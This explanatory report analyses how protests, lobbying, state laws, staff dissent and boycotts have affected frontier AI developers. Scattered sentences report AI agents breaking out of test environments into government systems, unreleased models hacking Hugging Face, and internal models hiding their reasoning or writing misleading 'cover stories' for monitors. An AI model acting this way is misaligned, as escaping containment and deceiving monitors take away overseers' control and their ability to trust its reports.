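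Companies might have built even more without the opposition, so record construction doesn't show that it has no effect. CBRE lists local approvals as a constraint alongside power and fiber connections. Only 1.4 percent of the capacity in the main markets was vacant, so a company that loses a site can't easily rent space instead. It has to find new land and start again in the queue for electricity. Even if it moves the whole project elsewhere, the computing power may arrive a year or two late.

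So far, there is much better evidence that the opposition has changed where companies build, and made building slower and more expensive, than that it has reduced the total computing capacity built. Whether less computing power would slow the development of the most capable models is a separate question. Statewide rules threaten the total more than county bans, which developers can escape by building in a nearby county. New York's moratorium lasts only a year and covers a state with high electricity prices. Texas matters more, because it is one of the places developers go when other states refuse them.

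## Have campaigns aimed at frontier AI itself had any effect?

Voters could reject data centers in November because a rezoning or a permit needed their consent, but nobody gets to vote on whether a company trains a more capable model. Groups that want frontier AI slowed, stopped or regulated therefore have to persuade legislators and executives, and so far small teams of lobbyists have done better at this than marchers.

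### What the groups want

PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma, an engineer in Utrecht, started coordinating online with people who wanted an international pause on the most powerful systems. By August 2026 it had chapters in 15 countries, according to Shaastra's *Pause before you leap* (2026). PauseAI wants a treaty to halt the training of frontier models until developers can show they can control these models.

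Stop AI, a much smaller group in the San Francisco area, wants a permanent ban on AI that surpasses humans. Police have arrested its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors because of a threat it linked to a former associate of the group. Stop AI said it was committed to nonviolence and had warned the police about him. If Wasow's findings about the 1960s apply here, an attack by anyone connected with the movement would turn public attention from AI to crime.

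ControlAI, a nonprofit with fewer than 15 staff, wants governments to ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Most of its work is meeting with lawmakers.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no company paused. In October 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Republican strategist Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and the total eventually passed 100,000. The list is good evidence that the concern crosses party lines, but it gives little leverage because the signers are scattered across the world and committed to nothing beyond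 signing.

### A thousand people in London

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, the group's director, Joseph Miller, told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. On February 28, 2026, more than 300 people marched past the offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to PauseAI (2026), which called it the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. On November 21, about 1,000 people walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, according to *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper CiudadCCS. Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, reported only hundreds in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*. Two weeks later, another few hundred marched the same route with Extinction Rebellion and Pull The Plug, according to *Extinction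 Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

Participants can greatly overestimate turnout. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) recalled "thousands" at the February march, about ten times the organizers' figure.

Many more people share the marchers' worries than join them. In a 2023 YouGov poll for ControlAI, 60 percent of Britons supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans (Campaign for AI Safety, 2023). That would be about 32 million of Britain's roughly 54 million adults, and the November march drew about one in 32,000 of those supporters. The poll is old, and campaigners commissioned it, but even if true support were 20 percent, the march would have drawn only one in 11,000.

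### Why so few people march

Agreeing with a pollster takes almost no effort, but a march takes a Saturday, and one more marcher makes no visible difference. Benjamin Schmidt, a German activist who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign, used to assume that if anyone tried to build an uncontrollable machine, other people would deal with it, which is almost exactly Olson's free-rider problem. Walsroder Zeitung's *Warum die Sorge vor KI nur wenige Menschen auf die Straße treibt* (2026), which profiles him, calls the fear of a superior machine a niche worry. A Berlin rally that September was one of the first of its kind in Germany.

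Opponents of a data center can also point to a site, a hearing date and an electricity bill. The harm PauseAI warns about has no location and may never happen, and in the message test described earlier, warnings of extinction moved people least.

Others may stay home because they think they can't win, or doubt that the danger is real. Marion Meyers, an AI researcher turned campaigner, told Shaastra that a strong narrative presents AI as an unstoppable train. Miller finds it understandable that some people see the warnings as a marketing stunt, since many of the warnings come from the companies that sell AI.

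The protesters also want different things. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes the February coalition's range of motives as both a challenge and an opportunity. PauseAI asks for a halt to frontier training. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* asks for democratic oversight and regulation, and emphasizes copyright, surveillance and environmental damage. A broad list of demands brings in more people but gives a minister more ways to make a small concession. Nobody has tested which of these explanations matters most.

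Interest grew quickly in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, quit and warned that AI could wipe out humanity in the near future. Within days tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign, and volunteers organized an emergency protest, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* and Foot. But even if only 20,000 signed up, the November march drew at most one in twenty of them. PauseAI has yet to show that the people who signed up will act together.

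Small protests can work, as they did against GM crops, but that campaign could pressure supermarkets and had Green parties in government, whereas PauseAI has neither advantage.

### Lobbying the British Parliament

ControlAI started in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament. By May 2026, 125 British politicians had signed its statement, which describes superintelligence as a threat to national security and calls for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, about one in sixteen of its members, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff did most of this work, in more than 160 meetings, and roughly half of the politicians who were briefed and did not already support the campaign then signed. lgonza (2026) reports these figures in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*.

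Ordinary supporters secured few of the signatures. ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, which produced an estimated five to ten signatures. The campaign is therefore closer to expert lobbying than to a mass movement.

lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and judged it among the fastest and cheapest at recruiting politicians. Both writers belong to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on their draft. Their own comparison also contains a less flattering lesson. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in 2005, got around 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organizations. The government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and it became law in 2008. ControlAI signed up politicians more cheaply but has no law.

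ControlAI also faces much better-connected opponents. Over roughly the same period, lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their allies, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and DeepMind had 37 meetings on AI, while everyone outside the industry had 28 combined.

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed a cybersecurity bill amendment that the group had helped draft. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The softer statement had more support at Westminster, with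 93 signatories.

In October, however, the government added its own clause to the cybersecurity bill that would give ministers broad powers to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). In November, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), a report by MPs, listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of a power to stop a dangerous system. On November 30, Burnham said that humans must always keep control over AI (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

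ControlAI may have helped, since it had spent nearly two years explaining the issue to the people who would vote on the bill, and its ally had tried to add emergency powers to the bill. But Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto, months before ControlAI's first meeting, to introduce binding rules for the most powerful models. AI agents had also recently broken out of test environments and got into government systems. In September, Burnham's deputy, Louise Haigh, told the unions' annual congress that the government should "heed the warnings" of those at the forefront of developing the technology. She was referring to insiders, though campaigners were protesting at Downing Street the same day.

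### The Senate vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill by one vote. The bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied for the ban, arguing that companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tied the ban to federal money for broadband so that it would fit into a budget bill.

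Opposition to the ban was unusually broad. Forty state attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators, from both parties, wrote to Congress, as did 17 Republican governors. More than 140 organizations signed a joint letter. The AFL-CIO, child-safety groups, musicians and Steve Bannon all objected, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against the ban in The New York Times. Few of the opponents were mainly worried about frontier models. Musicians wanted to keep Tennessee's law against AI imitations of their voices, and parents wanted state rules on chatbots and social media.

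Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on June 29 to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and performers' likenesses. Opponents said the exemptions were hollow because even an exempt state law could not place an "undue or disproportionate" burden on AI. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and offered an amendment to delete the ban. The amendment passed 99 to 1 early on July 1.

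The Senate was less united than the final count suggests, because even Cruz voted for the amendment once he had lost. Democrats held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to remove the ban. The contest was over a few votes, including Blackburn's. Her public objections, about children and creators, were the ones campaigners had raised, which makes this one of the better documented cases of influence over AI policy. Governors and attorneys general probably mattered at least as much. They were defending their own powers, and Republican senators find them harder to ignore than advocacy groups.

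Professional advocates without a mass base helped by circulating letters and explaining what the clause would do. They also had the advantage of defending the status quo. Companies got nothing in the text that July but kept trying. Supporters failed to attach a similar ban to the annual defense bill later that year, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate draft that would override state laws continues the same dispute.

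### California's SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, and it would have let the attorney general sue violators. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including the student-founded Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several members of Congress opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

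Newsom then asked a group of academics to advise on frontier models. One of its leaders, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended transparency about safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party checks. Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

The companies gained from how SB 53 was drafted. It has no general duty of care and no shutdown requirement. A July 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, when it had already published the kind of safety framework the bill requires.

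Advocates with few staff and no large membership kept the bill alive after the veto, much as the unions did with their bill on AI firings, and kept the disclosure rules enforceable. The expert group gave Newsom a way to sign a law on a subject where he had just vetoed one, which resembles what Germany's Ethics Commission did for Merkel. Public pressure seems to have been a minor influence, since the 2024 bill had more famous supporters and more press coverage than the 2025 one but was vetoed.

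Such small organizations are also easy to burden. In August 2025, while SB 53 was pending, OpenAI subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Calvin said that the subpoena demanded private messages about the bill and that OpenAI was trying to intimidate critics. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the critics. Encode had only a few employees, so the subpoena was a greater burden for it than it would have been for a union with a legal department.

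Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026. Lansing (2026), in *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War*, counts him among the candidates Anthropic favored, which makes it harder to tell whether he won as an opponent of the AI companies or with their help.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, went further than SB 53 in one respect by prohibiting developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

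In New York the governor can negotiate changes to a bill before signing it. Governor Kathy Hochul spent six months on this one while technology companies and their investors pressed her to weaken it. Leading the Future, the industry-backed campaign fund, announced it would oppose Bores's run for Congress. In December, more than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign the bill unchanged. She signed it that month, after the legislature's leaders agreed to rewrite it.

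| | Passed in June 2025 | Agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $30 million | $3 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |

The companies removed the only clause that could have kept a model off the market and cut the fines by 90 percent. Advocates kept the reporting deadline, which is stricter than California's usual 15 days, and gained a new state office to oversee developers. Bores, the legislators and a few policy groups did most of the work. The parents' letter arrived late, and the testable part of their request, that the bill not be changed, was not met.

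### Staff who speak up

A developer's own researchers have the most direct leverage over it. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, attributes their bargaining power to high demand for a small pool of talent. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google let the contract lapse. Reis also cites evidence that such resistance has weakened as AI companies have taken on more military work.

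The most effective staff revolt so far aimed to reinstate a chief executive, not to slow AI development. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The directors had a legal right to dismiss him but couldn't run a laboratory without researchers.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Without making any threats, they asked the US government, rather than their employers, to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

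In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. Under his plan, developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

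Sacks has a point about costs. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1 percent of revenue at a company earning $20 billion and 20 percent at one earning $100 million. But a power to block training and a compulsory wait would bind the leading companies first, including Anthropic, and a company seeking only protection from rivals would be unlikely to ask for them. The plan could both help Anthropic and make the technology safer.

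PauseAI marched in February to demand that chief executives publicly support a pause, but the executives' later calls for a slowdown are weak evidence that the campaign influenced them, because they had held similar views for years. Altman wrote in February 2023 that the leading developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased computing power. Musk signed the pause letter a month later, and in May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In 2026 they went further by asking for an immediate slowdown. The employees' letter, which came weeks earlier and used much the same language as Amodei's title, may have influenced the timing. The hacking incidents, which embarrassed the companies and frightened their staff, may have done so too.

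### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

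OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Companies need confidentiality rules, and a researcher can break them with good intentions. But a company that wanted to punish inconvenient contact with an evaluator would also call it a breach of those rules. SB 53 protects safety staff who report dangers to the attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate. That list doesn't include private nonprofits such as METR.

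The episode suggests that staff pressure is closer to expert dissent than to mass organizing. Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* have no dues, officers, contract or strike fund, and they work for rival companies. People listen to them because of what they know, as with Berg's 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, although those biologists could stop the work themselves. A union would have given the three researchers a grievance procedure and colleagues obliged to back them, but they had only publicity. OpenAI's staff came closer to organizing for a few days in 2023, when nearly all of them threatened to quit together.

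Expert dissent can still build a movement. Coxon's resignation brought PauseAI UK more supporters in a week than it had gathered in three years of protests.

### Documented, plausible and claimed

The removal of the preemption clause in July 2025 is the best documented effect of organized pressure, though campaigners worried about frontier AI were a small part of the coalition. Advocates also got SB 53 and the RAISE Act written and brought to a vote. SB 53 already binds developers and the RAISE Act will from January 1, 2027, both in a form the companies could accept. In Britain, the 125 signatures and Sobel's amendment are on record, and ControlAI's part in them is hard to dispute.

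ControlAI plausibly made the British government's new clause more likely, and the employees' letter plausibly hastened the executives' call for a slowdown. But the incidents of 2026 would be enough to explain both outcomes. PauseAI's marches may have made the lobbyists look moderate, a radical flank effect, but no poll has measured this.

No government has adopted the prohibition ControlAI wants, and no company has paused frontier training because protesters asked it to. ControlAI (2026) goes further than the evidence when it says its first year proved that engaging democratic institutions directly on extinction risk works. It credits its work with hearings in the Canadian Parliament, and its briefings may well have led to them, but a hearing is only the first stage of influence.

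## Which kinds of pressure can reach frontier AI developers?

A company that ignores a march still needs land, electricity, chips, staff, customers and government permission, and opponents can try to withhold any of these. They can also try to change the minds of the people who build the models. The times in this table are rough estimates from past cases.

| Lever | Who has to give way | How long it takes | How a company could avoid it |
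|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking physical inputs | Local boards, utilities and state officials; national governments, for chips | Months to refuse a permit, a year or more before the loss hurts | Build in another county or country, or shift existing chips to training |
| Withdrawing labor | Executives | Days, if nearly everyone joins | Hire replacements, or leave more of the work to AI |
| Withdrawing custom | Executives and investors | Days to start, months to show up in revenue | Wait for new customers, or rely on large business contracts |
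| Suing | The company, or a judge on its behalf | One year to several | Settle, appeal or pay |
| Voting | Legislators and governors | Up to two years for an election, then more for a law | Lobby, move abroad, or keep a model for internal use |
| Changing minds among staff | Executives, through their own researchers | Unpredictable | Tell dissenters less, dismiss them, or hire people who agree |

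The fastest lever belongs to the developers' own staff. Most of the public has only the slower ones.

### Sites and chips

Frontier models need huge data centers, which nobody can hide. In *Press Play To Continue*, an essay against pausing AI, Leicht considers this lucky because it means governments have only a few large firms to watch.

A data center that is refused a permit usually gets built elsewhere, and a company that does lose capacity can choose what to cut. Suppose it planned to have 100,000 chips, half for training and half for serving customers, and refusals leave it with 90,000. If it keeps 50,000 on training, customers get 40,000, a fifth less than planned, and the next model arrives on time. So blocked sites may make chatbots slower or more expensive before they delay a frontier model.

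Chips are a narrower bottleneck. PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause* notes that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. It goes too far in calling Nvidia, which designs chips, a third monopoly, since Google designs its own. County boards have no say over ASML or TSMC, so only national governments can use this bottleneck. The moratorium bill from Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would restrict chip exports to keep developers from moving abroad. Leicht doubts this would work for long, since chip production can move and other countries could pool the chips they already have.

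### Staff and customers

In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in five days because the company couldn't run without them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest models. Some insiders want to stop training new models. If most of the researchers refused to work on the next one, executives would have to negotiate within days.

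AI researchers haven't refused to do the work. Anyone who quits alone gives up a good job and may leave the work to less cautious colleagues. Researchers' leverage is probably shrinking too. As AI systems take over more of the research, a strike will disrupt a developer less, just as a dockworkers' strike disrupts a port less once the cranes are automated.

Outsiders can try to persuade these employees. PauseAI says it protests outside developers' offices because reputation affects morale and recruitment. In 2025 Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London office, and told Transformer that a one-day protest doesn't pressure a company. No sign has emerged that his longer protest changed DeepMind's plans. The doubts Mills describes seem to come mostly from what employees saw the models do in tests.

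Customers have already tried a boycott. At the end of February 2026, OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon after Anthropic had insisted on limits to military use. Calls to cancel ChatGPT spread over a weekend, and by Monday Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store (*A ChatGPT boycott push has sent Anthropic's Claude soaring*, 2026). The campaign was still running in June, while OpenAI was considering a stock market listing (Caswell, 2026, in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). But ChatGPT was already losing ground to rivals, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, so the boycott probably caused only part of its losses.

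Boycotts are also hard to detect in this market. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports on a study of card payments by 174 million consumers, which found that the four main providers kept only 20 to 45 percent of their subscribers over a year. A provider that keeps 45 percent loses 55 of every 100 subscribers without any campaign, so a boycott that drove away five more would look like ordinary turnover.

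British shoppers who disliked GM soy could go to a supermarket that had removed it. Chatbot users have no similar option, because no leading chatbot comes from a company that has given up frontier development. People who leave one developer mostly finance another. Many critics of AI don't leave at all. In October Cyrus Beschloss, who runs the technology company Verb, said that people who call themselves anti-AI are using it anyway (TechSpot's *Would you really give up ChatGPT to shut down data centers?* (2026)). People can consistently use a chatbot and want rules for the company behind it, but their continued use makes a large boycott unlikely.

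### Courts and elections

Lawsuits work best for people a company has already harmed. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, about a year after they sued. The settlement didn't require the company to withdraw any model. That August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI. Within five weeks OpenAI introduced parental controls, though the bad publicity may have mattered as much as the legal threat. People who fear a future catastrophe have a much weaker case, because American federal courts generally require an actual or imminent injury.

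Elections can lead to rules that bind every developer in a country, so companies spend money to influence them. Leading the Future, the industry's campaign fund, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million, according to Transformer, while employee-led groups that want stronger oversight have far smaller budgets (Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026)). The industry's spending achieved little in the November elections. It may matter more afterwards, when legislators negotiate the text of a bill while few voters are watching, as they did with New York's RAISE Act.

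If a law covers only the release of a model, a company can keep the model internal and use it for research or to build its successor. Mills reports that people at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to do this with future frontier models. Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in 2025 that a movement might mistake such a retreat for a victory. Unreleased models were responsible for a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Boycotts and orders to take a model off the European market don't affect a model that nobody can buy, so only rules on training or internal use would reach it.

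### How frontier AI differs from earlier technologies

Frontier AI should be easier to pressure than most technologies because a handful of firms build it, much as a few companies dominated GM seed, and because it depends on expensive sites that need permits, as nuclear power does. Other differences, however, favor the companies.

More than a billion people use AI, whereas shoppers did not seek out the GM soy in their biscuits. PauseAI answers that a pause on stronger models would not affect today's chatbots. That is a fair point about its own proposal, but a ban on new data centers could raise prices or limit use.

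Governments also see AI as a contest with other countries. The best Chinese models now trail American ones by only months, so PauseAI is out of date in arguing that a ban in the United States, or even just in California, would pause the most advanced work because everyone else is far behind. Leicht expects computing power, capital and talent to regroup abroad after an American pause, where American voters could not influence their use. A treaty could prevent that, but any country that refused to sign could become a haven for AI development.

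Secrecy also makes AI developers harder to pressure. Opponents of nuclear power could see a reactor being built, but hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew what was wrong with GPT-6.1 Astra until the company had shelved it.

The companies also move much faster than earlier industries. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra within three months. At that pace, a developer would release 12 models in the three years that campaigners took to close most of Europe to GM crops, and 52 in the 13 years between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign took two decades to win a ban.

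Demands can also go out of date. Leicht gives the example of a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, which would be unworkable now. But the speed of AI development makes delay a more valuable tactic. A six-month hold-up meant little to a nuclear utility, but it could set an AI developer back two generations of models.

### Harrison's six cases

In *The Coming Wave*, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity always spread eventually. Harrison replied in "Have We Ever Said No?" (2023) that these technologies are poor guides to whether anyone can restrain AI, because individual inventors developed most of them without billion-dollar companies or an arms race behind them. Even if a technology eventually spreads, governments may be able to delay it for years.

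Harrison looked instead for technologies that had strong commercial or strategic backing and faced organized opposition. The last column shows Harrison's estimate of how many percentage points protest added to the chance of each outcome.

| Case | Outcome | Effect of protest |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Harvard's SCoPEx test shelved | 30–60 |
| | Britain's SPICE test canceled | 10–30 |
| Nuclear weapons | Kazakhstan gave up its arsenal | 5–15 |
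| | Sweden ended its weapons program | 1–15 |
| | President Reagan moved toward arms control | 20–40 |
| | Later arms treaties | 5–15 |
| Fossil fuels | Britain tightened its climate targets in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Nuclear power | Germany closed its reactors | 10–30 |
| CFCs | National bans in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| | Stricter treaty rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| GM crops | Europe's halt to approvals | 30–50 |

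Geoengineering here means spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. The Harvard team planned a trial flight in northern Sweden that would have released no particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups demanded that Harvard cancel the project, and about a month later its advisory committee put the flight on hold. The timing supports Harrison's estimate, but a university with a small experiment had far less to lose than an AI company.

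In Kazakhstan, protesters made the Soviet authorities cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989. But Harrison gives protest a small share of the credit for disarmament, because American diplomacy, money and technical help were so important.

Harrison reports spending only two to five hours on each case. The search was for cases where protest might have mattered, so the results can show that protest sometimes helps restrain a technology, but not how often. One reader noted that people had already used most of these technologies before restricting them. Waiting until AI is in use to restrict it could be too late, so geoengineering is the closest parallel, though it also has the weakest industry of these cases.

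Another reader, Mikhail Samin, objected that none of those industries could spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, and that governments didn't see any of them as so important to national competitiveness. Samin thinks AI is more like the railroads, and that policymakers will treat it like CFCs only when there is a clear scientific consensus about the danger. Harrison replied that the stakes had been high in earlier cases too. Germany's 2010 decision to extend the lives of its reactors was worth about €73 billion in extra profits to the utilities, and Reagan's advisers resisted arms control on national security grounds.

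Harrison was right that protest has sometimes beaten powerful interests, but Samin's objection has grown stronger since 2023. The largest technology companies expect to spend about ten times as much on data centers and AI in 2026 as the German extension was worth over many years.

### One demand or a broad coalition?

Campaigners disagree about whom to recruit. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs one clear demand, which for them is a pause under a binding treaty. They describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but said she needed more public support before she could act. They want to organize that support, but they refuse to ally with general anti-AI groups because they fear such alliances would make the cause look hostile to technology or even violent.

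Many on the left want a broader alliance. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues that a working-class coalition is forming in the fights over data centers, among conservative farmers in Michigan, suburban homeowners in Missouri, and teenagers and their parents in Georgia. If the alliance also included people worried about their jobs, child safety and the power of a few companies, its potential membership would be many times larger than PauseAI's.

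But the members of such a coalition might settle for different things. Suppose 100,000 people campaign together for a moratorium, of whom 50,000 mainly want lower electricity bills, 40,000 want to protect jobs and 10,000 fear extinction. A governor who makes data centers pay for their own power lines could lead half of them to stop campaigning without slowing the development of any model. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* expresses doubt that these groups can unite, because they disagree about what the threat is.

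PauseAI has this problem among its own members. In the comments on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. Another commenter relayed a fear that more skillful politicians would take over the movement's support. The example was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to restrain the railroads but which they may have ended up using against competitors. da Rui replied that a precise demand, trained members and a clear structure make a takeover harder. PauseAI's national chapters, for instance, use its name under a license that the central organization can revoke.

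Leicht rejects both strategies, arguing that a coalition broad enough to pass a pause would pass a bad one, because the people worried about catastrophe would be its weakest members. Congress might stop construction at home and leave the treaty for later. Leicht prefers separate groups with narrow issues, such as Encode, which has combined its standing as a youth organization with a campaign against AI-generated images of child abuse. For frontier models, Leicht would begin with transparency rules, then build up independent audits, and only then decide on stronger measures.

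Later events have weakened part of Leicht's case. Leicht expected moderates to keep away from the data center moratorium, and Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman did reject it within hours, but by November senior House Democrats were calling for one. Leicht's warning about details looks stronger, since the legislators who negotiated the RAISE Act gave up its ban on unsafe releases and kept its reporting rules.

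Broad coalitions have done best when they only had to stop something, as in the Senate vote to remove the ban on state AI laws, because their members didn't need to agree on an alternative. A treaty or a testing regime requires members to keep agreeing on details for years. ISAIAH, a diverse organization, has stayed together that long, but its leaders met constantly, and no AI coalition has yet built anything similar.

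### Preparing for a trigger event

Social Change Lab's researchers list five ingredients of a successful movement in Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*: shared grievances, trigger events, leaders with a story to tell, resources and political openings. They think trigger events mostly amplify existing movements, and they wrote that AI hadn't had such an event. It has now had several, including the hacking incidents and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic.

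Movements don't always need a disaster to succeed. Public opposition led Denmark's government to put off nuclear power in 1976, before any famous nuclear accident, and the campaigns against data centers grew without a disaster. But those campaigns were defending a site or opposing an unbuilt plant. A movement that wants to halt an industry that already operates probably does need a shock, because most legislators won't take on that fight in an ordinary year.

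The experts Harrison consulted thought building an organization before an opportunity arises mattered more than any other organizational factor. Anti-GM groups had been working since the 1980s when their chance came. This preparation is mostly dull. A volunteer in Australia described spending about six hours on a first email to a politician, then hearing from a staff member that no constituent had ever raised AI. The volunteer's group now shares sample emails, compares the replies, and sends an experienced member to a newcomer's first meeting if asked.

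Friendships also affect who turns up. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's study of people who applied to join Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. The applicants who went had more ties to other participants than those who withdrew, but didn't believe in the cause more strongly. This may help explain why so few of the people who signed up to PauseAI UK after Coxon's resignation marched in November. An organization can build those ties before an event, and it can also draft a bill and find a legislator to introduce it. These things are hard to do in the few weeks when the public is paying attention.

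### What a movement has to leave to experts

da Rui and Fournes name five conditions for a pause and think a movement can supply three of them: a public mandate, political will in several major powers, and the readiness to use an opening. They leave the other two, agreement among elites and a workable technical plan, mostly to experts and policy organizations.

A movement can win a law that requires tests before release, but it can't determine whether a test works. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" for the people who monitor them. A test that caught dangerous behavior last year may therefore miss it now. Inspectors enforcing a treaty would face a similar problem, because they would have to distinguish data centers training new models from those serving customers. Public pressure can't solve these problems,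 and specialists can't fully solve them yet either.

Voters, unions and citizens' assemblies have as good a claim as specialists to a say in how much risk is acceptable and what should happen while specialists are unsure. If the best testers can't tell whether a model is dangerous, someone has to choose between releasing it and waiting, and that choice depends on how much people value the benefits and fear the harm.
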